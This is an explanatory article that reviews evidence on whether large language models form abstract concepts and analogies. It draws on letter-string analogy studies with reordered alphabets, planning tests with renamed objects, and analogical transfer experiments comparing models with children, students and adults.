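# Can AI systems form general concepts and metaphors, or only imitate? The evidence from models and from human creativity

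## What is the dispute about?

A large language model, or "model" for short, is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and work through problems. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The models explain physics, write stories and produce metaphors. Researchers disagree about whether they do this by rearranging patterns from their training text or by forming general concepts that they can apply to new material.

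Geoffrey Hinton and Nick Frosst debated this question in Toronto on June 25, 2025. Hinton received the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for foundational work on AI. Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, was Hinton's first hire at Google Brain, according to the University of Toronto's *Toronto Tech Week* announcement (2025). In the edited excerpts in Radical Blog's *Is AI Creative?* (2025), Hinton credited AI models with "all sorts of analogies that people have never seen." He reasoned that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, holds more knowledge than any one person but has only about a trillion connections, while a brain has about 100 trillion. To fit so much knowledge into so few connections, he argued, GPT-4 must have found relations between very different pieces of knowledge.

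Hinton then described Frosst's view in his own words, telling him, "You think they're mimicking what's in the training data". In the excerpts, Frosst himself said that a model gets its knowledge in the first stage of training, and that later training with human feedback brings it out. He also allowed that Cohere's model might write better song lyrics than he does, but he doesn't use it for lyrics because he wants to express himself, and speed doesn't help with that. The two men could therefore agree that a model's output is good and still disagree about how the model produced it.

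### How a model learns from text

The network receives its training text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its parameters, the adjustable numbers that Hinton calls connections, start with random values. The network takes in a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. It repeats this across an enormous body of text.

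The program lowers the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the true next token. The value −log₂ p is also the number of bits needed to encode that token, so a token with p = 1/8 takes 3 bits and one with p = 1/2 takes 1 bit. Prediction and compression are therefore exactly linked, and a network that predicts better can encode the same text in fewer bits.

None of this determines what the network does internally to reach its predictions. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, distinguishes the task that shaped the network, next-token prediction, from the mechanism the network uses to perform it.

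### The compression argument

Hinton's reasoning, with the unstated steps filled in, runs as follows:

1. A model holds a great deal of knowledge in comparatively few parameters.
2. It cannot store every fact separately, because the facts would not fit.
3. It can save space by storing once whatever many facts have in common.
4. Some of what facts have in common runs between distant subjects, including subjects that nobody has compared.
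5. A model that has stored such a common structure can use it to produce something new.

Hinton's argument depends on storage space being scarce. To judge this, it is better to compare a model's capacity with the size of its training text than with the brain, since synapses and parameters are different things and a brain also has a body to run. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) used hundreds of trained models with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters to estimate that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that rate holds for larger models, GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, could store about 79 gigabytes. Its training text came to at least 570 gigabytes, according to *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). The rate varies with the set-up. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026),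 small networks that had to memorise random labels stored only about 0.78 bits per parameter. A lower rate would make space scarcer and so strengthen Hinton's argument.

Morris and colleagues also observed that their models memorised until they ran out of space. With larger datasets, the models then memorised less about particular examples and began to generalise, by which the researchers mean holding information about the process that produces the data rather than about one dataset.

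Step 4 is harder to support. It requires the savings to come from relations between subjects, but a network can also save space by storing simpler regularities once and using them everywhere, such as spelling, grammar, stock phrases and common word pairs. An ordinary file compressor, which has no concepts, shrinks English text to roughly a third of its length. Limited space therefore pushes a model towards some general structure but does not determine how abstract that structure is.

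Step 5 requires a stored relation to be available at the right moment, and people often fail at this. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants had to argue a case by comparing it with a popular film they had seen. 70% retrieved the film when the case resembled it on the surface, but 30% did when only the underlying situation matched. A model could likewise store a common structure and fail to use it.

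Hinton had earlier made a related claim, that a system cannot become really good at predicting the next word unless it understands the text. The statistician Andrew Gelman objected in *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding "glorified autocomplete"* (2023) that much of his own useful talk in research meetings is shallow association, which he can tell apart from stopping to reason. A commenter on the post pointed out that Hinton assumes understanding is the only route to good prediction. One could as easily assume that ChatGPT does not understand and conclude from its very good predictions that there is another route. The compression argument has the same gap. It gives a reason to look for abstract relations in models but does not show that models have them.

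### From repetition to analogy

"Mimicking" covers several kinds of behaviour. Suppose a model's training text includes the sentence "A narrow pipe lets less water through." The model might repeat the sentence word for word. It might imitate the style and write "A warm coat keeps more heat in", which has the same schoolbook tone but isn't about pipes. It might change the nouns and write "A narrow hose lets less petrol through." Or it might apply the abstract relation, that flow falls as obstruction rises, to an electric circuit and work out that greater resistance reduces the current.

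Only the last of these is an analogy as psychologists use the word. The standard account, structure mapping, comes from Gentner's *Structure-Mapping* (1983). It divides knowledge about a situation into objects, attributes of single objects (x is large) and relations between objects (x collides with y). Higher-order relations connect other relations, as when a collision causes a movement. To interpret an analogy, a person pairs each object in the familiar situation, the source, with an object in the situation that needs explaining, the target. The person then carries over the relations but not the attributes. If R(a, b) holds in the source, and a and b correspond to a′ and b′, the person hypothesizes that R(a′, b′) holds in the target.

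The comparison of water pipes with electric circuits shows the procedure at work. Gentner and Gentner (1983), in *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds*, set out these correspondences:

| Water system (source) | Electric circuit (target) |
|---|---|
| Pipe | Wire |
| Pump | Battery |
| Narrow pipe | Resistor |
| Water pressure | Voltage |
| Flow rate | Current |
| Flow rate rises with pressure | Current rises with voltage |
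| Flow rate falls as the pipe narrows | Current falls as resistance rises |

In the analogy between electricity and water, a wire corresponds to a pipe because they play the same part in their systems. Any likeness in shape is incidental, and the fact that water is wet and transparent, unlike electricity, does not weaken the analogy.

People also prefer to carry over relations that belong to a connected system rather than isolated ones, a preference Gentner calls the systematicity principle. When they compare an atom with the solar system, they carry over "the sun is more massive than the planet" to the nucleus and the electron, but not "the sun is hotter than the planet." Mass belongs to a system with attraction, distance and orbit, where a change to one affects the others, and heat is not part of that system.

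These rules depend on how the knowledge is organised, not on its content or who holds it. Researchers therefore don't need to decide whether a model is conscious or understands as people do before asking whether it draws analogies.

### Two sceptical positions

Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) formulate the strong stochastic parrot hypothesis in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* and test it with invented languages. According to this hypothesis, a model's behaviour reduces to "token co-occurrence statistics, surface-level syntactic patterns, and similar symbolic patterns". Such a model could imitate a style or replace water with petrol in a remembered sentence, but it could not apply the relation between obstruction and flow to a subject with a different vocabulary. Zimmerman and colleagues accept that models work by patterns, since almost anything counts as a pattern at a high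 enough level of abstraction, but they dispute the hypothesis's limits on which patterns a model can learn.

In the 2021 paper, Bender and colleagues made a different but overlapping claim. They described a language model as a system that stitches together linguistic forms "without any reference to meaning". They argued that training text contains only form, that a language model has no communicative intent and no model of the world or of its reader, and that readers supply the meaning. Much of the paper deals with the resulting harms, such as the spread of bias and text for which nobody is accountable, and it discusses models such as BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3. Evidence that a model uses abstract relations would refute the strong hypothesis and count against the claim that language models have no model of the world, but it would not affect the points about intent and accountability.

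Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, gives a more permissive account. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), he calls what models do "approximate retrieval". A database returns a stored record exactly, whereas a model reconstructs a likely continuation word by word, mixing remembered material as it goes. The wording can be new, and Kambhampati rates models highly as sources of ideas. But on his account the model adapts similar material rather than working the problem out, so something else has to check the answer.

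### Why a good answer is weak evidence

Kambhampati gives the example of the interview question "Why are manhole covers round?" The first candidates who heard it had to think. Once it appeared in books of interview questions, a good answer mostly showed that the candidate had read one of those books. The analogy between electric current and flowing water raises the same problem. Gentner and Gentner quote it from the leaflet of a 1976 lamp kit, and teachers have used it for generations, so a model that explains current in terms of water pipes could produce the same words whether it was repeating the analogy, adapting it or reasoning.

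The problem also arises with people. Gentner and Gentner asked whether people who say electricity "flows" use what they know about water to reason about it, or merely borrow the vocabulary. If they reason from the analogy, their conclusions about circuits should change with the analogy they use, in ways that shared vocabulary cannot explain.

Researchers can apply the same idea to models in several ways. They can search the training text for the answer. Zimmerman and colleagues looked for 19 strings from their prompts and answers in eight large text collections and found one, in unrelated contexts. Such a search can make copying a less likely explanation but cannot rule it out, and the text may contain a similar example even when the exact string is missing. Researchers can also set a counterfactual task, which changes a convention, such as the order of the alphabet, so that the remembered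 answer is wrong. They can test far transfer, in which the model must apply a solution from one subject to another that looks quite different. And they can examine the model's internal activity for something that stands for the relation itself.

Another method keeps a problem's structure and replaces its names, and its results have changed within a few years. Kambhampati's group gave GPT-4 planning problems from Blocks World, a puzzle about stacking blocks in a required order, and it solved about 30%. When the group disguised the names of the objects and actions, accuracy collapsed, as would be expected if the model relied on approximate retrieval. Ordinary planning programs had no difficulty with the disguised problems. OpenAI's later model o1 had additional training in reasoning. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), by researchers who had themselves argued for approximate retrieval,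 reports that o1 solved 37.3% of a set of disguised problems on which earlier models had scored zero. They titled their discussion "From Approximate Retrieval to Approximate Reasoning" but still judged o1 far from robust.

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested language models on 360 newly generated and much harder problems from eight kinds of planning task. A separate program checked every plan. With ordinary names, GPT-4.1 solved 20 problems, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. When random strings replaced all the names, they solved 0, 152 and 231. The best conventional planner solved 234 in both versions.

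Gemini's written reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the eight kinds of task from their structure alone, so memory may have helped there. But if memory explained the overall score, the new names should have lowered the score less on those four. By Corrêa and colleagues' figures, Gemini's total fell from 104 to 97 on those four and from 141 to 134 on the other four, a slightly smaller share. Names still mattered, since Gemini wrote much longer reasoning without the original ones. These results are strong evidence against retrieval that depends on familiar wording. They have less bearing on analogy, because a renamed puzzle keeps all its original relations and the model does not have to find them again in a different subject.

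## Can models solve analogies unlike those in their training text?

Renaming the objects in a planning puzzle tests whether a model depends on familiar wording. Letter-string analogies are a more direct test of analogy, because the solver has to find a relation in one example and apply it to new material. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed them in the 1980s to study analogy through problems that require very little background knowledge. A typical problem shows "a b c d" changing to "a b c e" and asks how "i j k l" should change. Most people answer "i j k m", replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet.

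The answer "i j k e" also fits if the rule is that the last letter always becomes e. Researchers score the more abstract answer as correct because most people prefer it, so some answers marked wrong in these studies are sensible under another reading of the problem.

### GPT-3 against students

*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) began the dispute by comparing GPT-3 with 57 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. *Nature Human Behaviour* published it in 2023. The problems used six kinds of change. The right-hand column below shows a harder form, which uses a gap of two places in the alphabet and became important in later studies.

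| Change | One-place interval | Two-place interval |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | a b c d → a b c d e | a b c d → a b c d f |
| Move the last letter forward | a b c d → a b c e | a b c d → a b c f |
| Move the first letter back | b c d e → a c d e | c d e f → a d e f |
| Remove a repeated letter | a b b c d e → a b c d e | a c e g i i → a c e g i |
| Fix a wrong letter | a b c w e → a b c d e | a c e g o → a c e g i |
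| Sort the letters | a d c b e → a b c d e | i m k o q → i k m o q |

Webb and colleagues made some problems harder by also altering the target. The target could run backwards, double each letter or use numbers in place of letters, and the hardest problems combined three such alterations. The prompt included one example of the change and the words "Let's try to complete the pattern", and GPT-3 had no special training on the task.

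GPT-3 did better than the average student. Its odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times the students' odds, so on problems that students solved half the time, GPT-3 would succeed about 64% of the time. Both did worse on problems that combined more alterations, and the types of problem that were hard for students tended to be hard for GPT-3 too (a correlation of 0.7). GPT-3 also did well when the target was a series of words. For example, if "a b c" becomes "a b d", then "cold cool warm" becomes "cold cool hot". Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired the ability to solve a broad range of analogies without direct training.

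Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that web pages discuss letter-string puzzles, so GPT-3's training text might have included similar ones. When they asked ChatGPT for an example, it supplied some. They also offered another explanation for why GPT-3 and people do badly on the same problems. If people find certain problems hard, the training text will contain few solutions to them, and a model that relies on that text will do badly on them too.

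### The alphabet in a new order

If the alphabet is reordered, remembering the usual order can mislead the solver, but the same six kinds of change still apply. The problem gives the new order at the start, so the solver doesn't have to memorise it. Suppose the order is m, q, a, t, z, and "m q a" becomes "m q t". What should "q a t" become?

In the example, m and q stay the same and t replaces a. In the new order t comes straight after a, so the last letter has moved one place forward. The letter after t is z, so the answer is "q a z". Wrong answers can also show what a solver missed. A solver who understood that the last letter moves forward but used the ordinary alphabet would answer "q a u". One who took the example literally and put t in the last place would leave "q a t" unchanged.

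Hodel and West shuffled all 26 letters, widened the interval to two places, and gave GPT-3 fifty problems of each type. With both modifications, it solved fewer than 10% of the problems in four of the six types. It did about as well as before on the other two, removing a repeated letter and sorting, in which every letter of the answer already appears in the question. Hodel and West showed their examples to the original study's first author, who expected people to find them much harder too. They then tested 121 undergraduates at the University of Washington, who scored about as well on the modified problems as on the originals.

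Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, varied the alphabet more gradually. They reordered 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, made seven alphabets at each level, and added two alphabets of non-letter symbols. They gave 14 problems each to 136 people recruited online, and the same kinds of problem to three GPT models. Averaged over all the alphabets, including the ordinary one, people solved 75.3% of the problems, GPT-3 48.8%, GPT-4 45.2% and GPT-3.5 35.0%. People's accuracy stayed roughly level across alphabets, while the models' accuracy fell when letters changed places and fell sharply again with symbols.

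Lewis and Mitchell also checked whether the models could follow the instructions. Given a reordered alphabet and one of its letters, GPT-4 named the next letter correctly at least 99% of the time and the previous letter at least 93% of the time. Although it could identify neighboring letters in the new order, it still failed many of the analogies.

People and models also made different kinds of errors. Of the human errors that Lewis and Mitchell examined, 39% followed a valid alternative rule, such as "replace the last letter with e", compared with 22% of GPT-4's errors and 6% of GPT-3's. The models more often applied a rule that did not fit the example, or gave an answer that followed no discernible rule.

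A longer study by Lewis and Mitchell, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), qualified the contrast. It tested 263 people and included the harder problems, in which the target changes form. People's accuracy fell from 75.4% on the simplest problems to 35.8% with one alteration and 26.0% with three. GPT-4's fell from 45.2% to 27.1% and 19.5%. People's ability to cope with a strange alphabet was therefore clearest on easy problems. On the hardest ones, both people and models did poorly whatever the alphabet.

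The journal version has a narrower title, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in GPT Models* (February 2025). Lewis and Mitchell said in a University of Amsterdam press release about the study, *Why GPT can't think like humans* (2025), that "GPT models often rely on superficial patterns rather than deep comprehension." The letter-string scores supporting that statement came from GPT-4 and older models, which had to answer without first writing out any reasoning.

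### Were the models only bad at counting?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the reordered alphabets had tested a different skill. They argued that a solver must convert each letter into its position in the new order by counting along the list, which language models did badly. A model capable of analogy might therefore fail these problems because it counted badly.

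Webb and colleagues tested this with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run short programs. Their 2024 preprint of the same title gives an example in which "q a h v" becomes "q a h m". GPT-4 wrote a program that looked up each letter's position in the shuffled alphabet. The program returned 12, 13, 14, 15 for the first string and 12, 13, 14, 17 for the second. GPT-4 identified the change as a two-place move of the last letter, applied it to "k w b f" and correctly answered "k w b t". Nobody had told it to use code or to consider the letters' positions.

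Without code, GPT-4 solved 21.7% of the problems. With code, its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of people who took the test online (99 at the one-place interval and 97 at the wider one). When Webb and colleagues told the code-capable version not to use code, it scored 22.5%, so the improvement came from the code. Written reasoning without code helped somewhat but left GPT-4 well below the human level.

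The match with people is less exact than it sounds. Webb and colleagues had to read GPT-4's long answers by hand, so their preprint used only 60 problems per interval for the version with code. The preprint's error count implies 40 correct answers at the one-place interval and 30 at the wider one. A sample that small could miss a moderate difference.

Lewis and Mitchell objected in their longer study that a solver doesn't need to know that b is the sixth letter of the shuffled alphabet, only which letter comes before or after it. GPT-4 could identify those letters almost perfectly. But when Webb and colleagues asked GPT-4 how far apart two letters were in the shuffled alphabet, for intervals between −2 and 2, it was right only 10.8% of the time.

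These results are compatible because the two checks cover different steps of the problem. Lewis and Mitchell gave GPT-4 a letter and a relation ("next") and asked for the other letter, as a solver does when applying a rule to the target. Webb and colleagues gave it two letters and asked how they were related, which a solver has to determine to work out the rule from the example. GPT-4 could often find the letter but not the relation. However, working out the relation is a large part of drawing an analogy, so it is difficult to dismiss this failure as the lack of a separate skill.

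GPT-4 used programs to replace letters with their positions, which turned a problem in an unfamiliar alphabet into an easy, familiar one, something like "5 6 7 8 changes to 5 6 7 9". Lewis and Mitchell argued that this defeats the purpose of letter-string problems, since Hofstadter and Mitchell had deliberately kept arithmetic out of them. Webb and colleagues answered that people also solve strange problems by turning them into familiar ones, and that GPT-4 found the conversion by itself.

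The counting reply is a strong argument against the view that GPT-4 could only repeat analogies from its training text. Webb and colleagues also ran the version with code on a second shuffled alphabet, in case the first had entered the training data, and got nearly the same results. But the reply does not show that GPT-4 alone had a flexible grasp of "next" and "previous", and it does not explain every failure. When Lewis and Mitchell moved the empty cell in a number grid away from its usual corner, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 47.7%, while people did no worse. GPT-4 could still say where the empty cell was.

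### Children, adults and models

In *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024) gave simpler letter-string problems to 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four models. All of them attempted five problems in the Latin alphabet, then equivalent problems in the Greek alphabet and in an invented list of keyboard symbols. The children knew the Greek letters and the symbols only as "secret code" letters. The models received the names of the Greek letters, such as alpha and beta, and had access to their earlier answers.

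| Group | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

The children are a useful comparison because they were not especially good at the task. GPT-4o and Llama beat them in the Latin alphabet, but with symbols the children performed at the same level as before and every model did worse than they did. A simple difference in ability would have kept GPT-4o and Llama ahead.

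Stevenson and colleagues then tested each rule separately. The models could repeat an item in any of the three alphabets, which requires no knowledge of the order. With the symbol alphabet, they had trouble finding the previous item or the item two places ahead. For some models this weakness was basic, since they also failed when asked directly about an item's neighbours. Claude 3.5, however, answered those questions about equally well in all three alphabets, while its score on the analogies dropped from 68% to 46%. Like GPT-4 in Lewis and Mitchell's check, it could give the order when asked but did not reliably use it in an analogy.

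Stevenson and colleagues limited the models to ten tokens per answer, which left no room to write out any steps, whereas a child could think before answering. The results therefore show what these models could do immediately. They are weaker evidence about what the same models could have worked out with more time, and they do not support a general conclusion about AI.

### From the meanings of words to symbols

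In a pure letter-string problem, the only relevant facts are the letters and their order. Solving an everyday analogy also involves deciding which facts matter, such as whether a dog is relevant as a mammal, a pet or an animal with four legs. Gentner's structure-mapping theory largely takes that choice as given. In *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024) designed problems that require solvers to make it, and tested 194 people, mostly undergraduates at Brown University, alongside several models.

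In one set, "square" went with "C C C", "rectangle" with "c c c" and "circle" with "C C". The solver had to supply the string for "oval", which is "c c" because an oval relates to a circle roughly as a rectangle relates to a square, and changing square to rectangle turned the capitals into small letters. Another set depended on the properties of single words. A horse went with four stars, an ant with six exclamation marks and a chicken with two exclamation marks. The solver had to infer from such examples that the number of symbols gives the number of legs and that stars mark mammals, so a human gets two stars. The training text is very unlikely to have contained these pairings.

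On the basic version of the first set, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama-405B did not score significantly below people. Older or smaller models did much worse. But Musker and colleagues noticed that a solver might be able to find the answer from the symbols alone. Someone who saw only "C C C", "c c c" and "C C" could guess "c c". They therefore built a version that required using the words. It paired items of clothing with parts of the body, and a single complete pair showed how the symbols encoded the relation. People and Claude 3 gave the expected answer about 70% of the time, and GPT-4 and Llama about 35%. Claude 3's result on this version is better evidence of analogy than its score on the basic one.

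Claude 3 also stayed close to the human level in all four conditions of the animal and family problems. GPT-4 scored about 70%, compared with 40% for people, when two non-numerical properties determined the symbols, but between 20% and 30% when the number of symbols mattered. These failures look like trouble with counting, which supports Webb and colleagues' general point that a weakness in one skill can hide an ability in another.

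Other differences have no such explanation. When Musker and colleagues changed the order of the example lines, people did as well as before, but all three models did significantly worse. When they replaced the words with unrelated ones, such as "banana" and "fireplace", people mostly ignored the words and completed the pattern of symbols. Claude 3 and GPT-4 could complete the same pattern without any words, but with the unrelated words Claude 3's score fell by about 50 percentage points and GPT-4's by about 60. The unrelated words did not make the counting any harder. Musker and colleagues concluded that models can reach human-level performance on such analogies, but probably by a different process.

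### What newer models can do

Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, tested five newer models on the reordered alphabet. They gave each model configuration 1,200 problems from Webb and colleagues' benchmark, with 100 for each of the six kinds of change at each interval. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected string exactly.

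| Model | One-place interval | Two-place interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.17% | 97.33% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.50% | 85.33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.67% | 76.00% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.33% | 62.67% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.67% | 29.50% |

GPT-5.4 missed 5 of 600 problems at the one-place interval and 16 of 600 at the wider one. Even at its lowest reasoning-effort setting, it solved 89.33% at the one-place interval. Long and colleagues describe no use of code execution, which had raised GPT-4's score from 21.7%, so GPT-5.4 apparently kept track of the new order without it.

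This settles the narrow question that Hodel and West raised. A language model can apply these six changes almost without error in an alphabet that conflicts with the one that appears so often in its training text. The earlier failures were specific to certain models and conditions. The result is also hard to reconcile with the strong stochastic parrot hypothesis, because a model that relied on which letters usually follow one another in text would give answers like "q a u".

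The models varied widely, though. GLM-5.3's accuracy fell by half when the interval widened, ending below the human baseline of 51.5%. Webb and colleagues measured that baseline with 97 online participants at the same wider interval. GLM-5.3 was also the slowest of the five models, taking 63.8 seconds per problem compared with 11.4 for GPT-5.4, so extra time alone did not produce good answers.

Human results on the wider interval differed between the two studies. Hodel and West's students did about as well on it as on the original problems, even with a shuffled alphabet, but Webb and colleagues' participants found it significantly harder than the one-place interval. The two groups were recruited differently and solved different numbers of problems. GPT-5.4's lead is large enough that the choice of group probably matters little, but whether Qwen's 62.67% is better than the human score depends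 on which group it is compared with.

Exact scoring is also a difficulty, especially for problems that require fixing a wrong letter. At the wider interval, Qwen solved only 3% of these, GLM 7% and Kimi 48%. Such problems are ambiguous because changing "a b c w e" to "a b c d e" could mean "restore the order" or "make the fourth letter d". In the 2024 preprint, GPT-4 with code missed all ten of its fixing problems at the wider interval, but every answer followed a valid alternative rule. Long and colleagues did not check whether errors followed alternative rules, so some of the low scores may reflect a different choice of rule.

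Long and colleagues also used only one shuffled alphabet, and acknowledged that their results do not establish how models would do with others. This limitation matters more in 2026 than it did in 2023, because Hodel and West and Webb and colleagues have published their alphabets and problems, so a newer model may have seen this kind of test, or even the same problems, during training. Webb and colleagues addressed that risk for GPT-4 by trying a second alphabet, but Long and colleagues did not repeat this control. Memory of the published problems probably does not explain the whole result, since the other four models scored much lower even though they could have drawn on the same public material. Testing with new alphabets would check this directly, and testing with lists of unfamiliar symbols would show whether GPT-5.4 can also handle the condition in which earlier models had the most difficulty.

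A model could still be using a weaker form of approximate retrieval, in which it learned a general procedure from worked solutions and followed it correctly with new letters. The procedure might be to list the positions, compare them and apply the difference. The model would then be reusing a method rather than remembering an answer, and many people solve the puzzles in much the same way.

Even perfect scores on many new alphabets would show only part of the ability to make analogies. In these tests, the source and target are short strings from the same alphabet, presented side by side. Someone who explains an electric circuit by comparing it to water pipes first has to notice that the two subjects are worth comparing.

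## Can models carry a solution from one subject to a distant one?

Psychologists distinguish retrieval, which is noticing a useful source, from mapping, which is matching its parts to those of the target. Letter-string puzzles test only mapping. According to the review *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), retrieval is hard because the candidates include everything the solver knows, and the useful one may have little surface resemblance to the problem.

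Researchers often use a hint to separate noticing a useful source from mapping it onto a new problem, a method that Novick and Holyoak (1991) trace to experiments from 1980. Participants read a text that contains a useful source and then try to solve a problem. Some are told that the earlier text may help, so they only have to map the source onto the problem. The others also have to notice the connection.

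### The general and the tumour

*Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) uses a problem from the psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor must destroy a patient's inoperable stomach tumour without harming healthy tissue. A strong ray would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in its path, while a weak ray would affect neither. One good answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at the same time, so that their effects add up only where they meet. Only 2 of Duncker's 42 participants reached this answer, both after prompting.

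Gick and Holyoak wrote a story with the same solution. A general wants to capture a fortress at the centre of a country, which will take the whole army. Many roads lead to the fortress, but all of them are mined. A small group can pass safely, but a large force would set off the mines. The general divides the army into small groups, sends each down a different road and has them converge on the fortress at the same time.

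The general corresponds to the doctor, the fortress to the tumour, the army to the rays and the small groups to weak rays. The match isn't perfect, because the mines in the story would destroy the army, while in the medical problem the rays do the damage. At a more abstract level the two cases match again, because both rule out sending the full force along one path. A comparison can also be too abstract to help. One participant learned from a story only that the general had found new information, so perhaps the doctor needed some too.

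Gick and Holyoak ran five experiments with students. These are the main results for the converging-rays solution, including incomplete versions of it:

| What the students had | Number of students | Reached the solution |
|---|---|---|
| No story | 50 | 8% |
| The story in front of them, with a hint | 47 | 76% |
| Three memorised stories, one of them relevant, with a hint | 12 | 92% |
| The same three stories, no hint | 15 | 20% |
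| Only the relevant story, memorised, no hint | 17 | 41% |
| The same 17 students, after a hint | 17 | 76% |

Without the hint, only 3 of the 15 students who had memorised three stories found the solution. Two of them gave partial answers and said they had not considered using the stories, so perhaps only one student noticed the analogy. The students without a hint recalled the general's story as well as those with one, so forgetting does not explain the failures. Having the problem in mind already did not help either. In another group, students worked on the tumour problem for ten minutes before they read the story, and 35% then found the solution without a hint.

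Students also found mapping harder when the story's problem was less like the one they had to solve. Gick and Holyoak wrote a version in which the general divides the army in the same way, but only to stage an impressive parade. With a hint, 49% of students carried the solution over from the parade story, compared with 76% from the attack story, even though the solution was the same in both.

### What helps people notice

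In *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, Gick and Holyoak (1983) tried to help participants extract the principle from a single story. Asking them to summarise the story, stating the principle outright or adding a diagram didn't help much. Giving participants two stories worked better. When they described what the stories had in common, they often formed a general schema, roughly "if one large force is impossible, use many small ones that converge". Those who formed a better schema were more likely to solve the new problem.

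The benefit of comparing stories was fragile. In *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) gave students the general's story and one about a fire chief who has a circle of people throw buckets of water at a blaze all at once. Of those who compared the stories, 47% solved the tumour problem without a hint, against 16% of those who read both without comparing them. In the next experiment, students spent half an hour on an unrelated questionnaire before they saw the problem. Only 11% of those who had compared two stories solved it without a hint, about the rate expected with no story, but the total rose to 71% after a hint. The students still remembered the solution but didn't connect it with the problem. Catrambone and Holyoak did get transfer without a hint after a week, but it took three stories, detailed questions about their common structure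 and a reworded problem.

The 2026 paper *Emergence is Overrated* argues from such results that people themselves are poor at distant analogy, so demanding it of machines sets an Olympic standard. This is a fair objection to anyone who treats unprompted analogy as an ordinary human skill, since a model that fails to notice an analogy has done no worse than most of these students.

### Two stories and two problems

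The same design is harder to use with a language model because the radiation problem has been a textbook example for decades, so a model that solves it may only be remembering the answer. To avoid this, *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?*, published in *Strategy Science*, used the tumour story as a source and tested participants on new problems. Participants also had to choose between sources, unlike Gick and Holyoak's students who were given a single relevant story.

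The participants were 199 business students and eight models, including GPT-4, DeepSeek V3 and o3-mini. Each read two stories, the tumour story and one about dolphins that illustrates survivorship bias, the mistake of drawing conclusions only from the cases that remain visible. Each then got one of two business problems. One was about supplying a factory and required splitting a flow and bringing the parts together, as with the rays. The other was about a personnel department's pilot study and required spotting survivorship bias. Each story therefore fitted one problem and was a decoy for the other. The hint was that one of the stories could help, but it didn't specify which.

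The table shows how often participants said they had used the tumour story. The GPT-4 figures come from the preprint *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?* (2025).

| Group | Used it where it fitted | Used it where it did not fit |
|---|---|---|
| People, no hint | 3 of 48 | 4 of 59 |
| People, hint | 12 of 46 | 6 of 46 |
| GPT-4, no hint | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| GPT-4, hint | 15 of 15 | 14 of 15 |

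People mostly missed the match, even with a hint. GPT-4 missed every match without the hint. With the hint, it found every match but applied the story almost as often to the wrong problem as to the right one. People were more selective, most clearly with the dolphin story. Without a hint, 13 of 59 people used that story where it fitted, and none of 48 used it where it did not.

The journal article's summary, that people overlook valid analogies and models do not, holds only for the trials with a hint. Without a hint, the models found the right story at a rate near zero, as the students did, except for Google's Gemma 3, which scored 100%. Even that score is doubtful evidence that Gemma 3 noticed the analogy, because the measure relies on a model's answer when asked whether it used a story, and a model that always answered yes would get the same score.

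The models that reason step by step before answering did better with the hint. Up to about 90% of their claimed matches were correct, and they solved between 60% and 100% of the problems, while the students solved roughly 10% to 35%. Their mistakes were also less superficial. Some models went from "targeted beams" to "targeted training programs", which share little more than the word "targeted". The reasoning models more often built a coherent argument on the wrong structure. For example, they inferred from the splitting of the beam that each department needed its own training, which has nothing to do with survivorship bias.

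A hint can mislead people too. In their first experiment, Gick and Holyoak told ten students to use a story in which the general digs a tunnel under the mines. Eight of them proposed some kind of operation to reach the tumour, compared with 43% of students in the other groups, although the problem says that operating is impossible. So part of what looks like a flaw specific to models may be an ordinary response to being told that a source is relevant.

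The near-zero scores may also reflect what the models already knew rather than an inability to transfer. Models often solved the survivorship problem without a hint and without claiming to have used the dolphin story. Survivorship bias is a familiar idea with a name, so a model that knows it from training doesn't need the story. The test only shows whether a solver used that story. All eight models are also well behind the best ones of late 2026.

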